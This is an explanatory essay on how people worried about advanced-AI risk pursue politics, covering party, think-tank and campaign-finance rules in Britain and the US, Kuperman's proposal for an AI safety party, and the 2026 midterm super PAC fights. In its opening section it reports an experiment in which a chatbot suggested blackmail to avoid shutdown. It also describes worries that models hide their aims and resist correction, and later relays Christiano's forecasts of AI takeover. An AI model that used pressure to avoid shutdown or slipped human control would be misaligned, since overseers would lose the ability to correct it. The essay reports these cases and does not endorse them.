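# Political Parties and Think Tanks for Advanced-AI Risk: Labour and Green Precedents and the Arguments For and Against

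## What parties, think tanks and campaign funds can do

Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers, engineers and campaigners fear that its makers could lose control of it, and that human extinction might follow. Advanced-AI risk, or AI risk for short, covers any catastrophe that very capable AI systems might cause, including loss of control. People who take AI risk seriously mostly agree that it belongs in politics, but they disagree about who should speak for them: a party of their own, parties that already hold seats, research institutes, or campaign groups with money to spend.

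The fear arises because developers train these systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and have no reliable way to check what aims the training has left in them. A model with unintended aims does limited damage while people can still correct it or switch it off, but one more capable than its makers might hide those aims and resist correction. Advocates point to early signs, such as an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026). The newspaper also reported that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, and think the forecasts overrate existing technology. Their assessment of existing technology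 will date quickly because the field changes month by month, but the demand for better evidence will still apply.

People who fear advanced AI look to governments because a company that slows down alone loses its lead to its rivals. A government can set binding rules for every company in its territory at once, and can negotiate with other governments about companies elsewhere. Some advocates want an immediate halt to all work on superintelligence, while others want more limited measures, such as rules that hold AI companies accountable for what they release.

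### Four forms of organisation

A political party runs candidates for office, and if they win, it gains votes in the legislature and perhaps control of ministries. A single-issue party seeks votes on one issue, even if its programme covers others. Political scientists use the broader term "niche party" for a party that competes on issues outside the usual left-right economic contest, as the early Greens did. A party answers to voters at each election and, in many countries, to members who choose its leader or candidates.

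Founding a party is cheap, at least in Britain. An organisation must register with the Electoral Commission before it can field candidates. According to Central FM, a Scottish radio station, this requires a leader, a treasurer and a nominating officer (two people can fill the three posts), a scheme for handling money, and a £150 fee. Fighting an election costs far more. In the 365 days before a general election, a party may spend £54,010 for each constituency it fights, or just over £34 million if it stands in all 632 seats in Great Britain, according to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?*. However few seats it fights, a party may spend just over £1.4 million in England. The Women's Equality Party relied on this allowance in 2019, when it spent just over £100,000 with only three candidates.

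These rules may soon change. Ministers asked the Electoral Commission to review the spending limits by July 2027 (*Letter to the Electoral Commission*, 2026). A separate bill would raise the maximum fine for breaches from £20,000 to £500,000. The House of Lords was still debating the bill in late November 2026, when *Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026) described the gaps that remained.

In the United States the tighter constraint is on gifts. An individual may give a national party $44,300 a year for its general work and a candidate $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for party committees*. Gifts to a super PAC, a type of campaign fund, have no such limit. A party would need 226 donors giving the maximum to match a single $10 million gift to a super PAC.

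In exchange, the party can work closely with its candidates. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with them, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains. The caps on contributions to parties still stand, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*.

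A think tank researches policy and tries to influence it without standing for election. It produces reports, draft clauses and briefings for ministers or legislators' staff, and its main cost is salaries. It answers to its board and funders, and voters cannot remove it.

Most American think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets their donors deduct gifts from taxable income. In return, they must not support or oppose any candidate for office. This ban is absolute, according to *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, published by the IRS, the federal tax authority. Charities may still hold public forums, publish voter guides and run registration drives, provided they favour nobody. A recent court challenge has not loosened the ban for think tanks. Two churches and two religious nonprofits brought the case,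 and a federal judge in Texas dismissed it in March 2026 without ruling on the constitutional argument. The plaintiffs have appealed, and the tax authorities plan new guidance for religious bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026).

These charities can legally do a modest amount of lobbying, which in tax law means trying to influence legislation. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) describes a scale of limits that most of them can choose to follow. A charity on this scale may spend on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly spending, 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest. The total is capped at $1 million, a limit reached when yearly spending is $17 million. An institute that spends $5 million a year could spend $400,000 of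 it on lobbying, including at most $100,000 on appeals to the public.

Fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen the scale. The rest are subject to a vaguer rule that lobbying be "no substantial part" of their activities. Either way, the limit restricts think tanks less than it seems to, because much of their ordinary work doesn't count as lobbying: nonpartisan research, testimony requested by a legislature, and talks with government agencies about anything other than legislation.

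Under the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, a charity in England and Wales may campaign for a change in the law if that would serve its charitable aims, but it may not exist to secure the change, and it may not support or fund a party or candidate. In the commission's own example, it would refuse to register a group founded to oppose a new runway, but would accept an environmental body that opposed the government's airport policy as one of several activities. By the same reasoning, a body that existed only to win a ban on superintelligence could not be a charity, but an institute for research and public education on AI probably could, and it might still argue for a ban.

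A pressure group tries to win public and lawmakers' support for a demand, also without running candidates. Its costs are staff and publicity, and it answers to its donors and any members. One example is ControlAI, a British nonprofit that sponsors online videos about the danger of extinction. In the United States, such groups often register as social welfare organisations under section 501(c)(4). They may lobby without limit, and the IRS lets them do some campaigning if it is not their primary activity, but they may not give money to federal candidates. Donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax, but as Chung notes, the public generally does not learn who they are.

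A British pressure group that is not a charity can campaign freely until an election approaches. According to the Institute for Government, in the year before a general election such groups, which the law calls non-party campaigners, must notify the Electoral Commission if they intend to spend more than £10,000, and register above £20,000 in England. Limits then apply to their spending in total, in each constituency and in support of any one party. The rules cover material that promotes supporters of a particular policy, even if it names no party. According to the guidance in *Charities, elections and referendums*, they can also apply to a charity if its material could show the public which candidates share its policies. Foreign organisations may spend no more than £700, which is a difficulty for a movement with much of its money in the United States.

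Campaign funds exist to help or defeat candidates, and the super PAC is the least restricted kind. Under the definition in the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, it may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them on advertising or canvassing, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must register within ten days of passing $1,000 in receipts or spending. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision freed companies and unions to spend on elections, and an appeals court then held in SpeechNow that the government could not cap gifts to groups that only spend independently of candidates.

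Super PACs must report their donors, but a donor may be another organisation whose own funders stay hidden. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* reports that some have had very few donors and that many fade after one election. A super PAC can therefore be set up quickly and is accountable to almost nobody except its donors. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, can give a candidate $5,000 per election, but an individual can give the PAC only $5,000 a year. Britain has no equivalent of the super PAC because its limits on non-party campaigners rule it out.

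### Why voting rules matter to a new party

Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat, so a candidate with 40% beats rivals with 35% and 25%. Britain, Canada and most of the United States vote this way. Under proportional representation, parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes, so a party with 6% of the vote gets about six seats in a chamber of 100. Many proportional systems add an electoral threshold, the share of votes a party needs to win any seats. Germany's threshold is 5%, so a party with 4.9% usually gets no seats.

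The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that plurality voting in single-seat districts tends to produce competition between two parties, a proposition now known as Duverger's law. He saw a mechanical cause and a psychological one. The mechanical cause is that the way votes are counted deprives small parties of seats. The Green Party of Canada, for example, took around 5% of the vote over the elections from 2004 to 2011 and won one seat out of 308. The psychological cause is that voters expect this, so those who prefer a small party vote for a larger one to avoid wasting their ballots. Politicians and donors make the same calculation.

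In Duverger's example, 100,000 moderate voters and 80,000 radical voters elect a single representative. If two moderate parties stand against one radical party, the radical party wins unless one moderate party gets more than 80,000 votes, leaving the other with fewer than 20,000. This is the spoiler effect, in which a small party takes votes from the larger party closer to its views and the more distant party wins. A party built on AI risk might therefore do the most harm to whichever rival was most willing to regulate AI.

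Duverger's law describes a tendency with many exceptions. Across 6,745 single-seat contests in 53 democracies, the two largest parties generally dominated under plurality rule, but third parties did not disappear. Some small parties in Canada, India and Britain win seats because their voters live close together. Voters worried about AI are not obviously concentrated in any one area.

Voters' priorities matter as much as the rules. Salience is the weight people give an issue when they choose how to vote. A voter may favour strict rules for AI but still vote based on food prices. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most Americans support government rules for AI. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

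A party has issue ownership when the public sees it as the natural champion of an issue, as many voters see the Greens on the environment. A large party can respond to a small rival by accommodation, adopting the rival's position, for instance by promising to close nuclear plants to win back Green voters. Partisan polarisation occurs when supporters of rival parties move to opposite sides of a question, as Democrats and Republicans did on climate change.

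### From expert advice to mass politics

For about a decade, people worried about AI risk put little effort into elections. Rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading influential institutions that the danger was real, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Many of the people trained with this money went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The argument became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months, and in November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Both efforts still aimed mainly at executives and ministers. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest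 models, after both chambers had passed it.

By 2026 part of the movement was trying to reach the general public. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that research was now plentiful and that the field needed people who could explain it. The Future of Life Institute had paid for 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. View counts are weak evidence of persuasion. Hank Green, whose science channel carried an episode that ControlAI sponsored, said he still leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us was silly.

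The movement found allies on both the American right and left. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader endorsed a shared declaration on AI policy, as did labour unions and a conservative think tank, though many of these allies do not share the fear of extinction. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump attacked the movement as "doomers", and campaign funds on both sides spent money in the 2026 elections. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, complained that the money had polarised the field, with policymakers either embracing AI safety or pushing back against it.

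### Four positions

Some advocates want to found a party on AI risk now, so that voters could support the cause directly and other parties would risk losing votes by ignoring it. Others want to work through the existing parties, with donations, endorsements and candidates in primaries. Supporters of think tanks put expertise ahead of votes because they think officials need workable rules and people who understand the technology. A fourth group holds that any party built on the issue would damage AI governance by turning a shared danger into one faction's cause.

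Much of the dispute is about facts. The case for a party depends on whether enough people would vote on AI risk, or whether even a small vote would push larger parties to adopt some of its positions. Labour parties grew from unions with large memberships, which AI risk lacks, and Green parties began with an issue that many voters ranked low. Supporters of think tanks have to show that research changes policy and does not just repeat its funders' views. The warning against any party depends on the claim that a party would polarise the issue. The longest record for testing that claim is American environmentalism, which once had strong support in both parties.

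## The case for founding a party on AI risk

In September 2025, Oliver Kuperman published a detailed proposal for such a party, *The Case for An AI Safety Political Party in the US*, on LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated the dangers of AI for years. Kuperman (2025) argued that AI is unlikely to become safe without federal government action, that lobbying will not move the government far enough, and that a party could do so with acceptable downsides. Readers voted the post down. Kuperman told a commenter that he mainly wanted to learn why nobody had seriously pursued the idea, and he later published a revised version, *The Case for a Pro-AI-Safety Political Party in the US*.

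Kuperman starts from the race among AI companies. The first company whose AI can speed up AI research could use it to build a better system, and then the next, and might soon be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Every company therefore has a reason to hurry, including those whose leaders are worried. Kuperman also objects to leaving the decision to a few executives. An executive whose child was dying of cancer, for example, might rush ahead in the hope of a cure and accept a risk that the public would refuse.

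Besides restraining the companies, the federal government could spend far more than they can on safety research. Kuperman suggests $100 billion a year, less than 15% of the American defence budget. The National Science Foundation, which he treats as the main federal source of this funding, spent $20 million on AI safety across 2023 and 2024.

Lobbying for these policies would be difficult. Kuperman cites a finding by the political scientist Amy McKay that it takes 3.5 lobbyists working for a new proposal to offset one working against it. AI companies can also afford more lobbyists than their critics can. A party's bill would meet the same resistance in Congress, so a party would help only if it made legislators fear losing their seats. Kuperman relies on that fear more openly in a later post, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, which argues that Congress often ignores popular policies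 when no member's re-election depends on them. He notes that most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, yet federal law still forbids it. The example raises a doubt about his earlier proposal, because the Libertarian Party has campaigned against drug prohibition since the 1970s.

Kuperman thinks a new party could bring AI risk into national debates, attract reporters and make strict regulation respectable, even though he does not expect it to win. Above all, he thinks it could frighten a larger party into moving toward its position, as he believes the American Greens did to the Democrats on climate.

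### Why the party would talk mostly about other things

The first version of the proposal made AI the party's primary focus. A commenter objected that almost nobody cares only about AI safety, and that even a voter who ranks AI first may give it less than a fifth of the weight in choosing a party. Kuperman agreed, conceding in the revision that a party devoted mainly to AI would probably fail, and called instead for a centrist party that spends 10–25% of its time on the subject. A party that talked only about AI would look unserious, and its elected members would still have to vote on taxes, health care and war.

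The rest of the programme would be moderate and broadly liberal, so that neither left nor right could dismiss AI safety as the other side's cause. It would also promise help for people who lose their jobs to AI. Kuperman mentions a dividend funded by AI companies, a universal basic income and a federal job guarantee, and would pick whichever was most popular.

This answers the objection but somewhat weakens the argument. If a party wins 5% of the vote while spending four-fifths of its time on other subjects, a rival that wants those voters back cannot tell whether to copy its AI policy or its tax policy. Kuperman replies that the leaders' priorities matter more than the voters' reasons. A leader who cares about AI can bargain with votes won on other issues, much as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did with vaccines. This reply holds for a private bargain with a presidential candidate, but it gives less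 support to the hope that votes alone will push rivals towards AI regulation.

### What 5% of the vote would cost

To estimate the price, Kuperman added up the spending of each of 31 presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2024, including spending by outside groups tied to them, and divided each total by the candidate's percentage of the vote. The average was $10.5 million per percentage point. He then adjusted for inflation as if every campaign had spent its money in January 2004, which overstates the correction, and got $18 million per point. At that rate, 5% of the vote would cost $90 million, which he regards as close to the worst case. Other rates from the same data give much lower totals.

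| Rate, adjusted for inflation | Cost per point | Cost of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 31 campaigns | $18.0 million | $90 million |
| Average of third-party and independent campaigns | $10.4 million | $52 million |
| Jill Stein, Green, 2024 | $4.2 million | $21 million |
| Chase Oliver, Libertarian, 2024 | $1.2 million | $6 million |

The range is wide partly because the method is crude. Randall Terry, an independent, spent $270,000 in 2012 and won 0.01% of the vote, or nearly $27 million per percentage point, which raises the average. Oliver spent less than $500,000 and won 0.4%, but many of his voters would probably have backed any Libertarian on the ballot, and a new party has no such established supporters.

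Kuperman found that campaigns with larger budgets paid more for each point, and that total spending accounted for about 69% of the variation. He takes this as good news for small parties, but it also implies that a small party's costs per point will rise as it grows. Apart from Stein, the Libertarian Gary Johnson was the only candidate who ran twice and grew substantially. Between 2012 and 2016, spending on his behalf rose from $3.1 million to $13.3 million and his share of the vote rose from 0.99% to 3.28%, so each additional point cost about $4.4 million, compared with $3.1 million for the first. He also faced two unpopular opponents in 2016, which may have helped him. No minor candidate in the data did better than his 3.28%, so any estimate of the cost of reaching 5% is an extrapolation.

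Kuperman's data don't include Kennedy, whose 2024 campaign was by far the most expensive recent attempt. The campaign had spent $61.4 million by the end of September, according to the FEC (2025), and ProPublica's *American Values 2024 Aka American Values And Av Pac Independent Expenditures* (2024) lists about $15 million more in spending by a super PAC. Kuperman puts Kennedy's average in the polls at around 5%. If all those supporters had voted for him, each point would have cost about $15 million, near the top of Kuperman's range. But Kennedy withdrew in August and finished with 0.5% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Presidential election, 2024*.

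Ross Perot, a Texan billionaire, did far better in 1992, before Kuperman's data begin. He spent more than $60 million, most of it his own, and won 18.9% of the vote as an independent. That is a little over $3 million per percentage point, or perhaps $8 million in today's money. So $90 million could be enough for 5% if the party had a candidate whom many people wanted to vote for, though money alone would not secure one.

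### Getting on the ballot

Stein and Oliver also had the backing of established parties when they sought places on the ballot, which a new party would lack. Kennedy's campaign expected to need about 1 million signatures and $15 million to appear on the ballot in all 50 states, according to Michigan Public's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wants to get on the ballot* (2024). Kennedy said paid gatherers charge about $15 a signature, CBS News reported. Adding $15 million to the estimate based on Stein's campaign raises the cost of reaching 5% from $21 million to about $36 million.

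A good part of the money spent on ballot access goes to lawyers. Kennedy's super PAC set aside up to $15 million to get him on the ballot in 12 states, including $5 million to $6 million for legal challenges. Richard Winger, who publishes the newsletter Ballot Access News, told Michigan Public that over the past century only Perot in 1992 had reached every state's ballot without suing. The rules can also be severe, as in Texas, which in 2024 gave independents ten weeks to collect 113,151 signatures, all from registered voters who had not voted in a presidential primary.

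Even so, a new party would find it easier to contest the presidency than seats in Congress. Winger said that state legislators care little who runs for president but a great deal who runs for legislative seats. No third party has contested more than a quarter of House seats since 2000, he told Michigan Public's *Elon Musk wants to launch a competitive third party* (2025). In Tennessee a new party needs tens of thousands of signatures, while an independent presidential candidate needs 275, according to Ballot Access News' *Sixth Circuit Upholds Tennessee Ballot Access Restriction for Minor Parties*. These rules favour a candidate who runs for president alone over a party with a slate for Congress, although an AI law would have to pass Congress.

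A new party can qualify for public money if its presidential candidate wins 5% of the vote. That share, spread evenly across the country, would win no Electoral College votes, and even Perot's 18.9% won none. The FEC's *Public funding of presidential elections* explains that a new party's candidate who reaches 5% receives part of the grant available to major nominees, which was $123.5 million in 2024. The amount depends on the ratio of the candidate's vote to the average vote of the two major candidates. If those two averaged 47.5%, a party with 5% could claim about $13 million after the election. Its next nominee could claim a similar share before the following election.

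A party that wins less than 5% of the vote gets none of this money. The commission refused the Libertarians advance funding in 2012 because they had fallen short in 2008 (FEC, 2012). A party that reached 5% would recover about a third of its spending after the election if it had spent $36 million, and about a seventh if it had spent $90 million. Kuperman hopes instead for concessions from a major nominee, and he thinks even a 10% chance of winning them could be worth billions of dollars in government research on AI safety.

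### Perot's voters and Kennedy's bargain

His evidence that losing candidates can win concessions comes mainly from Perot and Kennedy. Perot campaigned against the federal deficit and free trade. The political scientists Ronald Rapoport and Walter Stone argued in *Three's a Crowd* that his 1992 vote set off a competition for his supporters. The Republicans moved towards several of his positions, notably in the Contract with America, the programme on which they won the House in 1994. Many of Perot's voters and activists then switched to the Republicans. On this account, a third party declines because a larger one has adopted its demands.

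That is close to what Kuperman wants for AI, but Perot's vote was nearly four times the 5% that Kuperman plans for, and Perot's supporters had demands that the Republicans could easily recognise. Perot also founded the Reform Party only in 1995, after the Republicans had already tried to win over his voters, so his record is better evidence for running a rich independent candidate than for founding a party. The party did not last, and its nominee in 2000 won less than half of one per cent of the vote.

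Kennedy got his result with far fewer voters. He dropped out, endorsed Donald Trump and became health secretary. He then cancelled hundreds of millions of dollars of funding for mRNA vaccines and ended American support for Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries. Kuperman thinks these decisions arguably did great harm, but also that they show how much a candidate polling at 5% can obtain. He accepts that Trump might have done some of this without Kennedy, but finds little sign that Trump would have gone so far.

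One bargain is weak evidence, and Kennedy had a famous surname and a following built over many years. He also ran as an independent rather than as the leader of an established party, and set up minor parties in California, Texas and elsewhere to get round the harder ballot rules. Still, an office might be useful to someone worried about AI. *Draft Moskovitz the best last hope for constructive AI*, a later essay by Kuperman, points out that a president can restrict exports of AI chips and use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose more about their models. An official with the president's trust could press for both without waiting for Congress.

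### When a spoiler threat works

A small party can bargain because it might decide who wins. Kuperman treats this spoiler effect as an asset because the party can threaten to stay in the race, and the candidate it would hurt then offers something to make it leave.

Michigan's 2024 result gives an idea of how many votes the party would need. Trump won the state by 80,103 votes, or 1.4 percentage points, according to The Green Papers. Stein received 44,607 votes there and Kennedy, still on the ballot after withdrawing, received 26,785. Even if all of those people had voted for Kamala Harris, Trump would still have won. A party with 5% of the vote could overturn a lead of that size only if it took at least 64% of its voters from the leading candidate and the rest from the other. A centrist party that drew equally on both would leave the lead unchanged, so the moderation meant to keep AI safety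 nonpartisan would also weaken its threat to swing the election. The party could still offer its endorsement, but that would be valuable only if its voters would follow it.

The threat must also be believable. Suppose that in 2028 the Democrat favours AI regulation and the Republican opposes it. If the AI party stays in and tips the election to the Republican, it damages its own cause. Kuperman concedes that in this case the party might have to endorse the Democrat in swing states or leave the race. A Democratic nominee who expects that has little reason to offer concessions in return. The threat works best when the AI party doesn't mind which major party wins. Kuperman thought this was roughly the case in 2025, when he saw no established view on AI in either major party, but the threat weakens as soon as one of them becomes friendlier to the AI party's cause.

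A party could carry out the threat once, harming its own cause, so that larger parties would take the threat seriously the next time. This makes sense only for people who expect several more elections before superintelligence arrives.

Large parties can also respond to a new rival with legal challenges. In June 2024 Democrats were suing in at least four states to keep Kennedy off the ballot, according to MPR News' *Robert F. Kennedy Jr.’s campaign downplays polling, fundraising, ballot access woes* (2024). They had also complained to the FEC that his super PAC was illegally coordinating with his campaign by helping with signatures. An AI party that began to look like an electoral threat could expect the same treatment before anyone offered it a concession.

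### The nearest existing parties

In 2025, Kuperman found it odd that nobody had built a party around AI risk. Several parties have made AI or other new technology central to their identity, but for different reasons. The Australian Renaissance Party calls itself "AI-centric" and says that existing parties have failed to deal with automation. In *About the ARP*, it describes the danger as software replacing human thought and leaving people without purpose or dignity. The page proposes a managed transition, with members of parliament limited to a single term, and does not mention loss of control.

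The United States Transhumanist Party promotes technology that would extend human life and abilities. It backed five candidates for 2026, its largest slate so far, according to Independent Political Report's *United States Transhumanist Party Endorses Candidates in Arizona, Wisconsin*. One belonged to the Green Party, and another was an independent who was not listed on the ballot. Only 43 members voted on endorsing the Green candidate. He said the endorsement reflected his campaign's effort to build support outside the two-party system. The Transhumanist Party's chair said the independent's candidacy would help voters see that there are alternatives to the two main parties.

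Japan's Team Mirai has been much more successful. Takahiro Anno, an engineer and novelist, founded it in 2025, and in February 2026 it won eleven seats in the lower house with almost 7% of the vote, according to Existential Hope's *Supercooperation*. Its supporters discuss problems with a chatbot, which helps them draft policies for its legislators. The party focuses on using AI in politics and was not founded to warn of AI's dangers, but it shows how quickly a party focused on technology can enter a legislature that fills some of its seats by proportional representation. An American party with the same share of the vote, spread across the country, would probably win no seats.

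Denmark's Synthetic Party, launched in 2022 by an art collective and a technology nonprofit, is less relevant. *Denmark has a new political party led by an AI chatbot* (Fabiani, 2022) describes the party's leader as a chatbot programmed on the policies of Danish fringe parties since 1970.

A British campaign called ASVA shares the concern about catastrophe but is not a party. Under ASVA's *Founding Statement*, voters sign a pledge recognising that uncontrolled AI poses catastrophic and existential risks, and the campaign publishes how many have signed in each constituency. If enough people signed, candidates could see the votes at stake without anyone standing against them.

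### Whether there is time

Building a party takes years, and many of the people most worried about AI think there may be only a few years left. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto on 9 November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth and people would be powerless to stop them. He cautioned that no model can supply a probability and that any number is a subjective opinion, according to the transcript in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. In September he had put the probability of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio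 de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

Other forecasters expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) on when AI will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it did, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

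These forecasts concern different events, since AI could master every office job without escaping control, or escape before then. The panel also answered in April and May, before the advances in mathematics that alarmed Christiano in October. Its members expected AI to complete three-to-four-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model passed three hours while the survey was still open, which is some reason to think the later dates are too late as well.

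The difference matters a lot for a new party. Christiano's three years run to November 2029 and include only the 2028 presidential election, whose winner takes office in January 2029. There are five presidential elections before 2047. Even the fastest precedents took about two years. The Republicans issued their programme for Perot's voters nearly two years after he ran, and Kennedy became health secretary almost two years after he announced his candidacy. On Christiano's timetable, a party founded now could influence the 2028 campaign but would have no time to recover from a poor first result.

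Kuperman admits that it may already be too late, but argues that shortages of chips, money or energy could slow AI down, and that even a short delay or a modest improvement in safety would be worthwhile. This is a good reason to attempt something in politics, but it does not show that a party is the best use of the time.

### Whether an existing party could do the job

The commenter who doubted that people would vote on AI alone also argued that if there were enough voters to sustain an AI party, there would be more than enough for politicians in the existing parties to take up the issue. Kuperman replied that primaries favour candidates who please a party's base and its leading figures. He said Oliver became moderately well known as a Libertarian but would have got nowhere as a Republican. Kuperman also feared that party members would resent a takeover by outsiders.

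By Kuperman's standard, though, adoption by a larger party would be a success. The disagreement is about whether politicians need the threat of a rival party before they act. His marijuana example suggests that popularity alone is not always enough, but primary challengers and donors can also apply pressure.

Kuperman has since moved in that direction. *Draft Moskovitz* urges Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has given heavily to AI safety, to seek the Democratic presidential nomination. Kuperman expects that even a losing campaign could give Moskovitz influence over the eventual nominee, the same leverage Kuperman once wanted from a third party. By running in a primary, Moskovitz would avoid most of the cost of ballot access and would not split the vote in November, but he would face the primary voters Kuperman had earlier wanted to avoid.

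A commenter on Kuperman's later post also doubted this plan. The commenter would rather have a 10% chance of persuading whichever ordinary candidate wins to accept a treaty against superintelligence than a 1% chance of electing someone already committed to such a treaty.

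## The case for working through existing parties, and the 2026 American elections

The commenter's wish to persuade whichever ordinary candidate wins suggests a different strategy of working within existing parties to influence who gets nominated and what the nominees promise. This suits a country where two parties hold nearly every seat. In a district that reliably votes for one party, the winner of that party's primary goes to Congress, and a few thousand votes can decide the primary. A supporter of AI regulation who reaches Congress this way can try to persuade party colleagues and may join the committees that write the law.

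*2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics* (Richardson, 2025) argued that people worried about AI did not know who their base was, which messages worked or how much support to expect, and that they could find out only through real campaigns. Richardson hoped that a presidential candidate in 2028 might share a platform with candidates for Congress, ideally from both parties, and suggested starting with the 2026 midterms. The midterms did become the first large test, though people in the AI industry supplied much of the money.

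### Leading the Future and the crypto model

Opponents of strict regulation organised first. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Fortune (2025), it promised to support friendly Democrats and Republicans and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. It says it wants a national regulatory framework for AI. NOTUS, a Washington news site, calls that phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress twice declined to do that in 2025.

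The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 where they spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Democratic Senate primary and $40 million helping to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who led the Senate Banking Committee. The advertisements avoided crypto and focused on local voters' concerns, but politicians understood who had paid for them. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, said members of both parties were scared that the AI industry would do the same.

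Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, saw a weakness in the plan. Only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, so few voters cared which politicians the crypto industry disliked. AI is far more familiar, and many people resent it, so an attack from the AI industry might help the politician it targets.

### Backing friends or punishing opponents

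People worried about AI risk responded with Public First, led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third supports both (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The group wants transparency from companies that build the most capable models, export controls on advanced chips, and freedom for states to pass their own AI laws (HR NEWS, 2026).

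Public First in effect tells politicians that anyone who leads on AI regulation can count on help at the next election. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks sending this signal is much of Public First's purpose. Leading the Future, by contrast, in his view warns politicians that it will target them if they push for regulation without the industry's input (interview in Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

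Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together try instead to make the AI industry's money a liability for any politician who benefits from it. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups mainly campaign against candidates. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* describes a public website with the same aim, run by the progressive group Demand Progress, that shows which candidates Leading the Future supports and how much it spends on them.

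The two camps also disagree about what the problem is. Gage (2026) writes in *The AI factions* that Public First's side believes advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants both parties to take responsibility for it. The punishing groups think the problem is who controls AI, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. Someone who fears extinction may welcome their victories, but the winners might accept superintelligence if it had different owners.

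Punishment is the cheaper strategy, because a group can choose a few vulnerable targets. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. If supporters of regulation campaign almost entirely against Republicans, the Republicans who remain in office have little reason to vote for it.

### Alex Bores

The best-known clash between the two networks came in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires major AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents promptly. In November 2025 Leading the Future named him its first target, and three weeks later it promised to spend at least $10 million against him. Its advertisements attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a contractor for the immigration authorities,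 and over a donation made to help his first campaign by the super PAC of Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster. Public First's advertisements praised the RAISE Act.

Bores wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that his defeat would scare officials across the country away from regulating AI, and that a win would show that a candidate could withstand the industry's money.

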